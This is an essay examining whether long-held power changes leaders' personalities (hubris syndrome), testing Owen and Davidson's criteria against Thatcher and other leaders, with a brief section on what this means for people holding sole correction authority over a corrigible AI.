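# Hubris syndrome: whether long-held power changes a leader's personality, and what that would mean for people in sole control of advanced AI

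## What hubris syndrome is, and why it matters for control of AI

Hubris syndrome is a proposed psychiatric condition of people in power. Its proponents hold that power makes some previously normal heads of government and chief executives contemptuous of advice, messianic and reckless, and that these leaders usually recover after losing it. David Owen, a physician and former British foreign secretary, proposed the idea in 2006. Few people doubt that some leaders behave this way, but there is disagreement about whether power is the cause.

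### A prime minister in her eleventh year

Margaret Thatcher was Britain's prime minister from 1979 until her own party forced her out in November 1990. Her friend George Younger ran her campaign when a fellow Conservative challenged her for the leadership in 1989. A few weeks after she won, he told her to soften her language on Europe, change her closest advisers and spend more time with MPs. She heard him out and came to the House of Commons more often, but she kept the advisers and the language. In *Leadership elections*, Younger (1993) wrote that in her final months she "was not listening as much as lecturing", and he described her treatment of Geoffrey Howe, one of her most senior ministers, as increasingly rough.

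Nigel Lawson, her chancellor until October 1989, went further. The London Review of Books' *The View from No 11*, a review of his memoirs, quotes his complaint that her press secretary encouraged a chauvinism in her that began as a caricature of her views, until she "started to live up to her caricature". In 1989 Lawson pressed her to keep the government's stated commitment to join the European exchange rate mechanism. By his account, she told him never to raise the subject again and said "I must prevail."

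None of the others came as close to saying that her character had changed, and Howe, whose resignation opened the way to the contest that ended her premiership, did not say it at all. In his resignation speech, Howe (1990) counted some 700 meetings with her over 18 years and said that trying to persuade colleagues from within had become "futile". He objected to her policy on Europe and to the casual or impulsive remarks with which she kept undoing agreed positions.

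Lawson and Howe may have been biased against Thatcher, since both had resigned after long disputes with her. Younger was still loyal, so his remark about lecturing carries more weight, but even he attributed her fall mainly to a disagreement over Europe between her and much of her party. Hindsight can also make a remark look like a symptom when, at the time, it could have passed for a candidate's ordinary confidence. On the day she called the 1987 election, Thatcher told an interviewer that she intended "to go on and on and on". According to The Independent's *Going on, and on, and on*, she later regretted the phrase because it led people to call her arrogant.

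Records from before the alleged change are therefore better evidence than recollections. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation (2014) holds one such record, a description of Thatcher's personality by the private secretary who handled foreign and defence affairs for her from 1981. The secretary wrote it on leaving the post in June 1984, more than six years before her downfall, so it could not have been an attempt to explain that downfall.

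### Syndrome, disorder and change

Owen (2010), in *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen*, defined a syndrome for an audience of psychiatrists in New York as a group of symptoms that occur together more often than apart. This definition leaves the cause open, since doctors can agree that certain features go together long before they know why. Owen also said that it was not his place, as a lapsed neurologist, to call hubris a disorder. The paper he and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson had published the year before included the question "An acquired personality disorder?" in its title.

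"Acquired" is the contentious word. A personality disorder is a lasting pattern of thinking, feeling and dealing with other people that causes serious trouble, and it begins by early adulthood. Narcissistic personality disorder, the one most like hubris syndrome, is a pattern of grandiosity (an inflated sense of one's own importance, ability or entitlement), need for admiration and lack of empathy. Someone who has it at 55 should have shown signs of it at 25. A personality change, by contrast, is a departure from a person's established character. It can happen at any age, and the best-known examples follow brain injury or brain disease.

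Hubris syndrome would be a change of personality in a healthy brain. The psychiatrist Selten (2023), in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, calls it a "non-organic personality change" and concedes that psychiatry has no diagnostic category for such changes. He suspects there are others, and suggests that the low-level paranoia of many prisoners may be one.

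The distinction between a personality disorder and a later change in personality is also less firm than the definitions suggest. Owen cited follow-up research in which only 46 to 50 per cent of people diagnosed with narcissistic personality disorder still had it later, while 4 of 20 patients who had not met the criteria at first later did. If a supposedly lifelong disorder can come and go, late onset alone does not prove that a leader has something other than narcissistic personality disorder.

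Psychiatrists work from two manuals, which now classify personality disorders differently. The fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) sorts them into named types, such as narcissistic and antisocial. Under the eleventh revision of the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD), in use since 2022, clinicians first decide whether a patient has a personality disorder, and then which of five broad groups of traits describe it. Selten would place hubris syndrome in two of those groups: dissociality, which is disregard for the rights and feelings of others, and disinhibition, which is acting without thought for the consequences.

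Neither manual lists hubris syndrome, so it has no official threshold. An author who writes that a named president or prime minister had the syndrome is making a personal judgement, usually by comparing published records with a list of 14 features that Owen and Davidson drew up. The condition could still be real. In The Conversation's *Hubris, power and the correct way to topple dictators*, Owen pointed out that post-traumatic stress disorder took 20 years to win acceptance, and he guessed that hubris syndrome might need another 20. The comparison proves little, because proposals that are never accepted also go unrecognised for years.

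### Where the idea came from

In ancient Greek, *hubris* meant something closer to insolence than to pride. Athenian law treated it as a crime, typically an assault that shamed the victim, and Aristotle thought people committed it for the pleasure of feeling superior to the person they humiliated. In modern English, the word means excessive pride and usually doesn't imply a victim.

Owen wanted the concept of hubris to include the victim again. He told his New York audience that contempt was a defining element of hubris for the Greeks, and that it does far more damage when it comes from someone in power. He admitted that narcissistic personality disorder involves contempt too. His other reasons for preferring "hubris" to "narcissism" were tactical. He thought leaders would hate being called narcissists, and he doubted that the syndrome would get the attention it deserved as one more variety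 of an existing disorder. Those are sensible reasons for choosing a name, but they have no bearing on whether the condition is a separate one.

The other source of the idea is the philosopher Bertrand Russell's phrase the "intoxication of power". Russell thought that a necessary humility keeps human pride in check, and he used the phrase for a kind of madness that people step towards when they lose that check. Owen calls it a good short summary of hubris syndrome. The metaphor fits his theory well, because drink makes people behave in ways they otherwise would not, and its effects wear off. But many people also believe that drink brings out what was already there, so the phrase could also mean that power reveals a leader's personality rather than changing it.

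Owen had worked in both neuroscience and politics. He told Bushnell (2014), in *Interview with the Rt Hon Lord Owen*, that he did neuroscience research before entering Parliament and kept working in his laboratory at St Thomas's Hospital in the mornings for two years after his election. He was foreign secretary from 1977 to 1979 and later helped found the Social Democratic Party. In 2002 he began to lecture on illness in heads of government. According to *Introduction to the topic of Hubris Syndrome*, on his website, he then published an article on hubris in the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine* in 2006, a short book in 2007, the much longer *In Sickness and in Power* in 2008, and the paper with Davidson in the neurology journal *Brain* in 2009. In 2011 he helped set up a charity, the Daedalus Trust, to promote research into how power affects personality.

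Few psychiatrists have watched heads of government as closely as Owen did. But he also led a party against one of the people he writes about, Thatcher, in the 1987 election, and he named two recent leaders, Bush and Blair, in the subtitle of a book about the syndrome. He joked about his position at the start of the New York lecture, remarking that it must be a hubristic trait to define a new syndrome some forty years after giving up clinical medicine.

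He always meant the idea to cover more than politicians, and he has applied it to bankers and the heads of industrial companies. The Carlat Report's *Environmentally induced narcissism*, a podcast episode for psychiatrists, extends it to artists, priests and gurus. Selten would count overwhelming success as a trigger alongside power.

### Three accounts of the same behaviour

If a leader treats colleagues worse in the tenth year than when they joined, power may have changed the leader's character. This is Owen's claim of acquired change. He says such leaders are often well qualified and experienced when first appointed, and give electors or boards no warning. Selten adds that exaggerated pride and open contempt make it hard to win elections or build a brilliant career, so most people who develop the syndrome probably functioned very well beforehand. If this account is right, careful vetting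 before appointment achieves little, because there is nothing yet to find. The remedies have to work later, through limits on how long anyone holds power and through people who watch the holder for signs of change.

A second possibility is selection, meaning that people who already have such traits are more likely to win and keep power. Owen's view of Franklin Roosevelt gives this some support. He thinks Roosevelt had many hubristic traits (features of the syndrome) but not the full syndrome, and that some of these traits made him a vibrant and charismatic leader. If boldness and self-belief win elections, leaders will tend to have those traits even if power changes no one. Leaders with these traits may also stay in power longer, so the longest-serving would look the worst, which could be mistaken for an effect of time in office. If selection is the explanation, a term limit merely replaces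 one such person with another, and reformers should look instead at how people compete for power and who decides the winner.

Unmasking lies between the two. The traits were present from the start, but the person had to restrain them because superiors, rivals and voters could punish arrogance. Power removes those restraints. Selten's argument about careers does not rule this out, since it shows only that successful people hid their contempt from those whose support they needed. If unmasking is the explanation, anyone choosing a leader should ask how the candidates have treated people who could not retaliate, and anyone constraining a leader should make sure that the restraints still apply after the appointment.

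The accounts lead to different expectations about what an observer with good records would find:

| Account | Before power | While holding power | After losing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired change | Ordinary confidence; takes advice in private as well as in public | Contempt and recklessness appear, or grow markedly, after the person gains power | The traits usually fade |
| Selection | The traits are already visible, and commoner in winners than in losing rivals | Little real change, though many more people are watching | The traits persist |
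| Unmasking | The traits show only where they carry no penalty, for instance with juniors | The traits emerge when a particular restraint goes, in whatever year that happens | Behaviour improves under renewed restraint; the disposition remains |

The last column should help distinguish acquired change from selection, but there is hardly any evidence to fill it. Owen judged that George W. Bush's hubris seemed to ease in retirement, and that Tony Blair seemed as carried away by it as ever three years after leaving office. Selten knows of no study that has followed such people systematically, and says that anecdotes suggest a lasting lack of self-criticism. Even good evidence that hubris persists after people lose power would not show whether power caused it, because a change caused by power might not reverse.

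Telling acquired change from unmasking is harder still, because from a distance both look like a reasonable person who became unreasonable in office. Owen emphasises the role of "toe-holders", people close enough to a leader to speak bluntly. Roosevelt had the adviser Louis Howe, who called his ideas stupid to his face. Howe died in April 1936. The following February Roosevelt announced a plan to enlarge the Supreme Court, which the Senate rejected by 70 votes to 20, and Owen thinks the loss of Howe probably explains the misjudgement. He also thinks the minister William Whitelaw restrained Thatcher until he left the cabinet. But unmasking would lead us to expect the same pattern, with a leader behaving well around a frank adviser and badly once the adviser has gone. To choose between the accounts, an investigator needs to know how the leader, before gaining power, privately treated people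 who could not answer back.

Nor do the accounts exclude one another. Ambitious people with hubristic traits may win more often, and then grow worse.

### The question for AI

The same uncertainty bears on plans for controlling advanced AI. A corrigible AI is built to accept and assist correction, retraining and shutdown by the people in charge of it. It does what these overseers decide, so a change in their character can change what it does. This dependence is greatest under sole correction authority, where the AI accepts corrections only from one person or a very small group. If power alters character, a person's good sense and good intentions when appointed are weak evidence of how they will act in their tenth year. If power instead reveals a character that was already there, the people who made the appointment may have seen only restrained behaviour. Careful choice would be enough only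 if hubris in leaders were explained entirely by which people gain power. Even then, the choosers would have to recognise as dangerous some of the traits that had helped the candidate succeed.

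## How to apply the diagnostic criteria to a leader's record

Owen and Davidson's 2009 paper in *Brain* turned Owen's idea into criteria that an outsider can apply to a particular leader. It lists 14 features and specifies how many a leader must show. The features count only if the leader has held substantial power for some time and began to show them after gaining power. Owen and Davidson also excluded leaders whose behaviour a mental illness could explain.

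### The fourteen features

Nine of the features resemble criteria for recognised personality disorders in the DSM's fourth edition, which was current in 2009. Seven match narcissistic personality disorder. One matches antisocial personality disorder, a lasting disregard for other people's rights, and one matches histrionic personality disorder, a pattern of attention-seeking and exaggerated emotion. Owen and Davidson called the other five unique, because they found no counterpart for them among the manual's criteria. In shortened form, the handout that Owen gave his New York audience listed them like this:

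| No. | Feature | Counterpart in the DSM's fourth edition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sees the world mainly as a place to use power and win glory | Narcissistic |
| 2 | Chooses actions that will make them look good | Narcissistic |
| 3 | Worries too much about image and presentation | Narcissistic |
| 4 | Talks about their work in a messianic, exalted way | Narcissistic |
| 5 | Treats their own interests and the nation's or organisation's as the same | None ("unique") |
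| 6 | Speaks of themselves in the third person or as a royal "we" | None ("unique") |
| 7 | Trusts their own judgement too much and despises advice and criticism | Narcissistic |
| 8 | Believes they can personally achieve almost anything | Narcissistic |
| 9 | Feels answerable to History or God instead of colleagues or the public | Narcissistic |
| 10 | Is certain that History or God will vindicate them | None ("unique") |
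| 11 | Loses touch with reality, often while growing isolated | Antisocial |
| 12 | Is restless, reckless and impulsive | None ("unique") |
| 13 | Lets the moral rightness of a broad vision outweigh practicality, cost and results | None ("unique") |
| 14 | Fails through overconfidence, having ignored the details of policy | Histrionic |

An outsider can check some of the criteria, such as messianic talk and the royal "we", from speeches and interviews. Contempt for advice and loss of contact with reality mostly show in private, so an assessor needs witnesses who were present. For each feature, it helps to record who reported it, when they wrote, and how the leader behaved on the same point before taking power. Without that earlier behavior for comparison, the criteria measure only how hubristic a leader looks, not whether the leader changed. Owen (2011), in *Psychiatry and politicians*, accepted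 that people who develop the syndrome often had hubristic traits long before they led anything.

At least one of the "unique" labels looks wrong. The DSM-IV criteria for antisocial personality disorder include impulsivity or failure to plan ahead (criterion 3) and reckless disregard for safety (criterion 5). In his handout, Owen matches both to loss of contact with reality, which they hardly resemble, and then labels recklessness and impulsiveness unique. Someone who has been reckless since adolescence could therefore be scored as having a feature that is supposed to be unique to hubris syndrome.

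### How easily a leader can qualify

Owen and Davidson suggested that a leader has the syndrome if they show at least three of its 14 features, including at least one that is unique to it. Owen later said that without a unique feature the diagnosis "must be suspect".

There are 364 ways to choose three features from 14. Of these, 280 (77 per cent) qualify, and the other 84 fail because all three features are among the nine shared ones. If recklessness is not counted as unique, 244 qualify. Leaders with more than three features qualify more easily. Across all 16,384 possible combinations of present and absent features, 15,812 qualify.

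Two leaders can therefore receive the same diagnosis with no feature in common. One might be preoccupied with image, choose policies to look good, and use the royal "we". The other might despise advice, lose touch with reality and act recklessly. This can't happen with narcissistic personality disorder, even though it is looser than most medical diagnoses. The DSM requires five of nine criteria, so any two patients share at least one.

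The features also overlap. A leader who is certain that History will vindicate them has already accepted History as their judge, so this one belief meets features 9 and 10, one of which is unique to the syndrome. If the leader also shows excessive confidence in their own judgement, which is closely related, they have the three features needed for a diagnosis. Politicians often say that history will prove them right, so a common remark can bring a leader close to a diagnosis. Selten found that 12 of the 14 features refer to grandiosity, all except loss of contact with reality and recklessness, so six features in a leader's record may all be evidence of the same trait.

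Small errors add up over a list this long. Suppose an assessor wrongly credits an ordinary leader with each feature one time in twenty, and that the errors are independent. About 2 per cent of ordinary leaders would then meet the rule, rising to about 13 per cent if the assessor is wrong one time in ten. These figures are only illustrations, because real errors would cluster, as someone who dislikes a leader tends to see many faults at once. But they show that the result depends heavily on the standard of proof for each feature, which Owen and Davidson's rule doesn't set.

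### The five leaders who met the criteria

Owen and Davidson considered 18 American presidents and 26 British prime ministers from the previous hundred years. They judged that five of the 44, about 11 per cent, had definitely developed the syndrome: President George W. Bush and Prime Ministers David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair. They put question marks against others.

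That figure is the closest available estimate of the base rate for heads of government, meaning how common the condition is in the group before an assessor knows anything about the individual. The estimate is weak, partly because the same two people wrote the criteria and gave the verdicts. Even if all 44 verdicts were right, there are so few cases that the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 24 per cent.

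The list of cases had grown over the previous three years. Owen's first article, in 2006, discussed three leaders, whom NEJM Clinician names as Thatcher, Blair and Bush. He deliberately chose living examples, so the shortness of that list means little. A 2008 article of his added Lloyd George, and the *Brain* paper added Chamberlain. Chamberlain died in 1940, so Owen must have either learned more about him or read the same record differently.

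Knowing how a career ended may also have influenced the verdicts. Owen (2012) writes in *Thatcher's disciples do her no favours by covering up her illness* that all four British leaders were forced out by their own MPs. He follows the Greek idea that hubris leads to nemesis, so for him a downfall fits the diagnosis. If their gambles had succeeded, the same behaviour might have been remembered as courage.

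Winston Churchill's case shows how much applying the criteria depends on judgement. In the summer of 1940, within months of his becoming prime minister, his wife Clementine noticed a change in him. She wrote to warn him that he was said to be so contemptuous that people would soon stop offering ideas. Contempt is feature 7, and she was a sympathetic witness who thought it was new. An assessor could easily find two more features in his wartime speeches and working habits. Yet Owen believes that Churchill had hubristic traits but never developed the syndrome, partly because her letter checked him, and calls him a phenomenon who fits no known category. Owen may well be right, but an assessor could not reach that conclusion by applying the rule.

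Owen and Davidson also estimated when the syndrome began in each of their five cases. The last column lists events from around that time.

| Leader | Took office | Time in power at onset | Events around onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neville Chamberlain | May 1937 | About 1 year | The threat of war with Germany |
| Tony Blair | May 1997 | About 2 years | The Kosovo war |
| George W. Bush | January 2001 | About 2 years | The aftermath of 9/11 and the invasion of Iraq |
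| David Lloyd George | December 1916 | About 2 years | Victory in the First World War and the election of December 1918 |
| Margaret Thatcher | May 1979 | About 9 years | A third election win and the loss of her deputy, William Whitelaw |

Only Thatcher fits the popular picture of a leader who slowly becomes corrupt over a decade in power. The other four had been in office for about two years or less when they changed, which fits poorly with Selten's view that the risk is highest after eight or ten years. In most cases, a war or a big election victory came just before or during the change. Owen thinks that wars, or the threat of them, brought on hubris in Chamberlain, Bush and Blair.

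War makes the features harder to identify. A wartime leader speaks for the nation, appeals to history, consults fewer people and decides quickly, which can look like features 5, 9, 11 and 12 even if the leader's character hasn't changed. The fairest comparison is with another leader in the same crisis. Owen contrasts Blair with Bill Clinton, who he thinks stayed cautious throughout the Kosovo war. He bases the contrast largely on a television drama about the two men, so it illustrates his view but adds little evidence for it.

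The dates of onset are also uncertain. In New York, Owen said that 9/11 seemed to set off Bush's hubris, which would put the onset about eight months into his presidency. He also said that an important factor for Lloyd George was the resignation of his Conservative colleague Bonar Law in March 1921, when Lloyd George had been prime minister for more than four years. A synopsis of one of Owen's books on the bookseller ZVAB's website places Thatcher's symptoms in her last year in office, at least a year later than the *Brain* paper does. These dates are best treated as rough guesses when relating the onset of the syndrome to time in power.

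### Thatcher's record, feature by feature

Thatcher is a good case to practise on because so many colleagues left accounts of her. If the syndrome began in 1988, each feature should be absent or clearly milder in earlier records. One of the fullest collections of her colleagues' accounts is the historian Peter Hennessy's lecture *Tigress Surrounded by Hamsters* (1996). Hennessy admits that he isn't neutral about her, because he believes in government by cabinet discussion and she did not.

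**Contempt for advice (7).** There is plenty of evidence for this in Thatcher's record, but much of it dates from too early to show that power changed her. A few months before she first won power, she told an interviewer that as prime minister she "could not waste time having any internal arguments". This is a firm baseline, because the Margaret Thatcher Foundation has the transcript of a later interview in which the same interviewer reads her words back to her. After her first cabinet meeting, one of her ministers, Christopher Soames, complained to another that he wouldn't treat a servant the way she treated them. Hennessy concludes that insiders could plainly see many signs of an overmighty premiership from the start.

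There is better evidence that Thatcher's contempt grew. Younger, a loyal colleague, noticed that she became rougher towards Geoffrey Howe in cabinet discussions of Europe, and he remembered that the two had once worked together superbly. His account compares the same two people at different times. Owen also regards her contempt for Howe as a central sign, although in 2012 he illustrated it with a cabinet scene from the film *The Iron Lady*. An assessor can reasonably count this as an increase in contempt that was already there. However, this evidence is weaker because Europe was the subject on which she and Howe most disagreed.

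**The royal "we" (6).** The famous example is Thatcher telling reporters outside Downing Street in March 1989, "We have become a grandmother". The sentence looks less imperial in the transcript, *Remarks on becoming a grandmother*. She says "I" about a dozen times in the same short exchange, and most of her other uses of "we" clearly include her husband, as when she says that "we" hope to see some snapshots. She may have begun to say that the two of them had become grandparents and finished the sentence badly. One sentence can't establish a tendency, so an assessor needs counts of her pronouns over many years. Written records can also be inaccurate. The text in her own archive, probably typed in her press office, has "I'm a grandmother" without noting the change, and only a BBC recording preserves what she said.

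**Isolation and loss of contact with reality (11).** This criterion fits a date of 1988 better than any other. Whitelaw retired early that year, and Nigel Lawson thought that nothing restrained Thatcher from then on. Prospect's *The real reason Margaret Thatcher was brought down* (2019), a review of the last volume of her authorised biography, describes her relying more and more on a shrinking circle of loyalists and making more wilful decisions. She had agreed that her foreign affairs adviser, Charles Powell, should become ambassador to Spain, but then insisted on keeping him. The head of the civil service threatened to resign over this in June 1989, at almost the same time as Howe and Lawson threatened to resign over European monetary policy.

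The reviewer became Howe's special adviser in early 1988. He recalls a colleague telling him in his first days there that the prime minister was "going mad", and that half the people he would meet hadn't noticed while the others wouldn't discuss it. The remark is striking and its date fits exactly, but it is hearsay, published more than thirty years later by an aide to her chief opponent. Losing touch with reality is also a stronger claim than being isolated. In November 1990, when most of her cabinet told her that she risked defeat if she fought on, she gave up. She said afterwards that as a politician she could sense when a situation was slipping away.

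**Recklessness and impulsiveness (12).** The best-known episode began at the European summit in Rome in October 1990, where, according to Prospect, she said that she would veto any treaty on monetary union. Two days later she undercut her government's policy by telling MPs that the new European currency her own chancellor was proposing would not become widely used. Younger thought that she had argued "effectively, and moderately" in Rome and had let her feelings show only under questioning at home. One outburst would not meet the criterion, but Howe complained in his resignation speech of a series of such remarks. She had never been an orderly debater, however. Percy Cradock, a diplomat who worked with her on the future of Hong Kong in the early 1980s, called her way of arguing "unstructured" and "abrasive" and compared it to guerrilla warfare, though he thought it often worked.

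**Identification with the nation (5).** Anthony Parsons, Margaret Thatcher's foreign affairs adviser after the Falklands War of 1982, heard her dismiss people who wanted consensus as "Quislings and traitors". A quisling betrays their country to an enemy, so the phrase comes close to treating disagreement with her as disloyalty to Britain. She may have been joking or just angry, but if the remark does meet the criterion, it does so several years before 1988.

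**Vision before practicality (13) and hubristic incompetence (14).** The obvious candidate for both features is the poll tax, a flat-rate local tax that Owen lists among the reasons Thatcher lost her party's support. *The Hubris Syndrome* (Skidelsky, 2007), a review of one of Owen's books, links her huge political mistakes to the yes-men around her. A failed policy isn't enough to establish either feature, since cautious governments have failures too. An assessor should look for evidence that she received advice about the cost or practical difficulties and dismissed it. There is good evidence of restraint in earlier years. Hennessy calls her "a sensitive politician" who mostly knew what her cabinet, party and Parliament would accept. He points out that tax-funded health care and the BBC's licence fee survived her.

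**Messianic talk (4), unlimited self-belief (8) and the pursuit of power and glory (1).** In Thatcher's first summer as prime minister, an aide suggested she might need a holiday, and she answered "I must govern!" Hennessy says that she had often claimed to have "changed everything" since becoming party leader in 1975. After her fall she explained that "the believers had fallen away". These remarks date from before, early in and after her time in power, so they suggest a steady trait.

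There is little evidence for the other four features. The altered transcript suggests that somebody in her office worried about her image, but this isn't evidence that she did (2 and 3). Her colleagues' stories contain no clear example of her claiming History or God as her judge (9 and 10).

An assessor who accepts every plausible example, whatever its date, could credit Thatcher with ten of the 14 features. One who counts only what appeared or grew after 1979 would find about three: more contempt, isolation, and either the rash remarks about Europe or the royal "we". Owen and Davidson require three features, including at least one unique to the syndrome, so their verdict holds even on this strict reading. But the only evidence for the unique feature would then be her temper about one subject, Europe, or a single sentence about a grandchild.

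### Selten's revision

Selten thought the list a very good description of the syndrome but said that some of its items mix several symptoms together. In 2023 he proposed to replace the count with a set of conditions, all of which a leader must meet:

- The leader's personality has changed, and the change has lasted at least three months.
- The change came after the leader gained considerable power or achieved overwhelming success.
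- The leader now meets the general criteria for a personality disorder, apart from the usual onset by early adulthood.
- Grandiosity has appeared or markedly increased. Selten counts self-centredness and condescension as part of it.
- At least one of impulsivity, irresponsibility, recklessness and lack of planning has also appeared or markedly increased.
- No other disorder or medical condition accounts for the change.

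He required grandiosity because so many of Owen and Davidson's features refer to it. He required a second trait because, in his view, arrogant people do little harm unless they are also disinhibited.

The biggest advantage of Selten's criteria is that every leader who qualifies shares a trait, grandiosity. Owen and Davidson's rule can be met by 280 different sets of three features, while Selten's has four minimal combinations, each of them grandiosity plus one form of rashness. Selten's criteria also make change part of the definition of each trait. Under the older rule, an assessor can count a leader's lifelong habits and forget to ask when they began, which is easy to do with Thatcher. Figures of speech also lose their special status, so a leader's choice of pronoun would no longer decide the diagnosis.

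The revision also loses useful detail. Under feature 13, an assessor reading cabinet papers can look for a warning about costs that the leader overrode on moral grounds. "Lack of planning" gives less guidance. The revision omits isolation, although in Thatcher's case that feature best matches the supposed date of onset. Selten also doesn't say how large an increase has to be to count as "marked". If Thatcher treated Howe roughly in 1982 and more roughly in 1990, two assessors could agree on every fact and still disagree about the diagnosis.

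Two of Selten's conditions are also hard to reconcile. He follows the approach of the ICD, under which the disturbance in a personality disorder typically lasts two years or more and isn't confined to one social role. He waives only the usual age of onset, yet he accepts a change that has lasted three months. It is unclear whether his criteria cover a president who has been overbearing for half a year, or one who bullies ministers but is as considerate as ever to family and old friends. The second kind of case must be common if power works mainly by removing restraints, because a head of government can dismiss ministers but has no such power over family and friends.

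Selten didn't test his criteria on a set of leaders, and he avoided naming living people for fear of libel suits. There is therefore no count to compare with the 5 of 44, and we can't yet tell how many of those five would meet his criteria. When another psychiatrist suggested recasting Owen's criteria in 2011, Owen welcomed this as exactly the kind of informed criticism they needed and said that he lacked psychiatric experience himself.

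Neither version has passed the most basic test of a diagnosis, which is whether different experts reach the same answer. Psychiatrists usually check this by having several observers attend the same interview. Selten admits that powerful people are very unlikely to sit for one, and says a syndrome doesn't deserve scientific status if experts can't agree on who has it. Management researchers have tried for years to define and measure hubris in executives, with only partial success according to Nordberg, Homberg and Zeitoun (2025) in *Hubris and Leadership*.

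Researchers could still test whether assessors agree by having two or more of them separately score the same letters, minutes and diaries, with the dates removed and no account of how the career ended. If the assessors rated the late documents clearly more hubristic than the early ones, this would be better evidence of change than any verdict so far. For a single case, it makes sense to use Owen and Davidson's 14 features as a guide to what to search for, and Selten's conditions to decide whether the findings amount to a syndrome.

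The two versions of the criteria can give different results for a leader who was already unwell. Owen says he excluded anyone with an existing personality disorder or other psychiatric illness when he first defined the syndrome. Selten allows the diagnosis in addition to an existing personality disorder, so a lifelong narcissist who became much worse in office could receive both diagnoses.

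## How to rule out other explanations

Hubris syndrome is partly a diagnosis of exclusion, so an assessor can make it only after ruling out other causes of the same behaviour. Otherwise, they may blame power for the effects of a manic episode, prescription drugs or a stroke.

It makes sense to start with the conditions most likely to leave dated medical records and finish with narcissistic personality disorder, which looks most like hubris syndrome. Selten thinks mania, hypomania and the effects of amphetamines or cocaine are not so hard to tell apart from hubris syndrome. That may be true for a doctor examining the patient, but Owen was less confident about recognising mania from biographies.

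| Explanation | Supporting evidence from before office | Pattern in office |
|---|---|---|
| Bipolar disorder | Spells of high energy and little sleep, with normal or low periods between them | Behaviour comes and goes in episodes |
| Drugs or alcohol | Heavy drinking or long-term prescriptions | Behaviour follows doses or drinking |
| Brain disease | Often none; sometimes earlier strokes | Change shows at home too, and may come with problems of movement, language or memory |
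| Narcissistic personality disorder | Grandiosity, need for admiration and lack of empathy by early adulthood | The same traits continue |
| Hubris syndrome | None of the above; the person took criticism well, even from juniors | Change follows a gain in power and lasts |

### Bipolar disorder

People with bipolar disorder have episodes of depression and episodes of unusually high or irritable mood, called mania when severe and hypomania when milder. During mania or hypomania, a person may sleep little, talk fast, feel capable of anything and take foolish risks, so a hypomanic prime minister could show several of Owen and Davidson's features within a week. The main difference is timing. The first bipolar episode usually comes by early adulthood, and episodes usually end after days, weeks or months, whereas a change caused by power should last at least as long as the power does.

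Lyndon Johnson and Theodore Roosevelt had hubristic traits, but The Carlat Report notes that historians have also suspected bipolar disorder in both men. Johnson had mood swings and clear spells of depression long before he became president in 1963, including a deep one after a heart attack in 1955. During another depression, after surgery in 1965, he thought of resigning. To diagnose bipolar disorder, an assessor would also need evidence of highs. Johnson had been coarse and domineering for decades, and unless that behaviour came in spells, it suggests temperament more than hypomania. Roosevelt was famous for his energy well before he became president in 1901, so power did not create it. To attribute it to bipolar disorder, an assessor would want letters or diaries that show distinct episodes.

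The same doubt applies to Lloyd George, one of the five leaders who met Owen and Davidson's criteria. *Downing Street Blues*, Davidson's later history of mental illness in British prime ministers, lists Lloyd George among four who possibly had bipolar disorder, according to a review in the American Journal of Psychiatry. If he did have it, Owen's rule disqualifies him. Churchill was another of the four, although Owen doubts that bipolar disorder explains Churchill's depressions. Owen and Davidson therefore seem to disagree about who had one of the conditions that assessors must exclude.

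Owen tried to avoid such doubts by excluding anyone with a history of depression, since a biographer may record the lows of bipolar disorder and miss the highs. This precaution could exclude many leaders. By Davidson's count, 43 per cent of the prime ministers he studied had depression. If the same share of the 44 leaders in the *Brain* paper were ineligible, the five cases came from only about 25 people, and the base rate among those eligible would be 20 per cent instead of 11. Owen's definition also doesn't cover leaders who have been depressed, though there is no obvious reason why depression would protect them from the effects of power.

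### Drugs and alcohol

Amphetamines can make people restless, sleepless and overconfident, and doctors prescribed them freely in the 1950s. Anthony Eden, who became Britain's prime minister in April 1955, was taking Drinamyl, a mixture of an amphetamine and a barbiturate. He also had recurrent infections and high fevers because a surgeon had damaged his bile duct in 1953. In the autumn of 1956, without consulting President Eisenhower, he joined France and Israel in attacking Egypt, which had seized the Suez Canal. He resigned in January 1957 on his doctor's advice. His secretive gamble, about 18 months after he took office, looks much like the onset of hubris syndrome that Owen and Davidson describe in Chamberlain or Blair, but his illness or the drug might explain it instead.

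Eden had been foreign secretary three times, so an assessor can compare how he treated allies and advisers before his 1953 operation, after it and as prime minister. If he changed that year, two years before becoming prime minister, power is an unlikely cause.

John F. Kennedy's case is more contentious. He had severe back pain and Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands make too little of certain hormones. In April 1961 he approved a disastrous landing by some 1,500 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. Around that time several doctors were separately giving him amphetamines, injections of local anaesthetic and high doses of steroids. By October 1962, when he handled the Cuban missile crisis far better, a specialist had taken control of his treatment and reduced the drugs. The psychiatrist Gerald Russell, who supports Owen's work, saw a link between Kennedy's health and the quality of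 his decisions.

The war scholar Lawrence Freedman (2011), in *Mental states and political decisions*, thinks that Kennedy simply learned. In 1961 he inherited a plan that was already well advanced and failed to question the CIA and the military properly. Partly because of that failure, he was much more careful with their advice in 1962. Both times he had similar aims, to avoid looking weak and to keep the conflict from escalating.

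Two crises are too few to decide between these explanations, because Kennedy's medical treatment and his experience improved over the same 18 months. Freedman's explanation has the advantage of explaining what Kennedy did differently, which was to test the advice he received. Freedman concedes that Kennedy was in pain and not at his best when he met the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Vienna in June 1961. A better test would compare many smaller decisions with dated prescriptions. If Freedman is right, Kennedy became better at taking advice as he got used to power, which is the opposite of hubris syndrome.

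Drinking is harder to date than medication, because alcohol doesn't require a prescription. Richard Nixon behaved hubristically as president, but The Carlat Report suggests his drinking as a possible explanation and adds that in experiments even one evening's mild intoxication reduces empathy. But at least one psychiatrist sympathetic to Owen sees strong evidence of the syndrome in Nixon, especially after his landslide re-election in November 1972. That timing doesn't fit well, because the burglary that eventually ended his presidency took place in June, before the re-election.

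Nixon secretly recorded his conversations between 1971 and 1973, which allows an unusually direct test of whether drinking explains his contempt. If he was as contemptuous in morning meetings as he was late at night after drinking, alcohol alone can't explain it. To attribute his behavior to power, an assessor would also have to show that he was less contemptuous and suspicious as Eisenhower's vice president in the 1950s.

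### Brain disease

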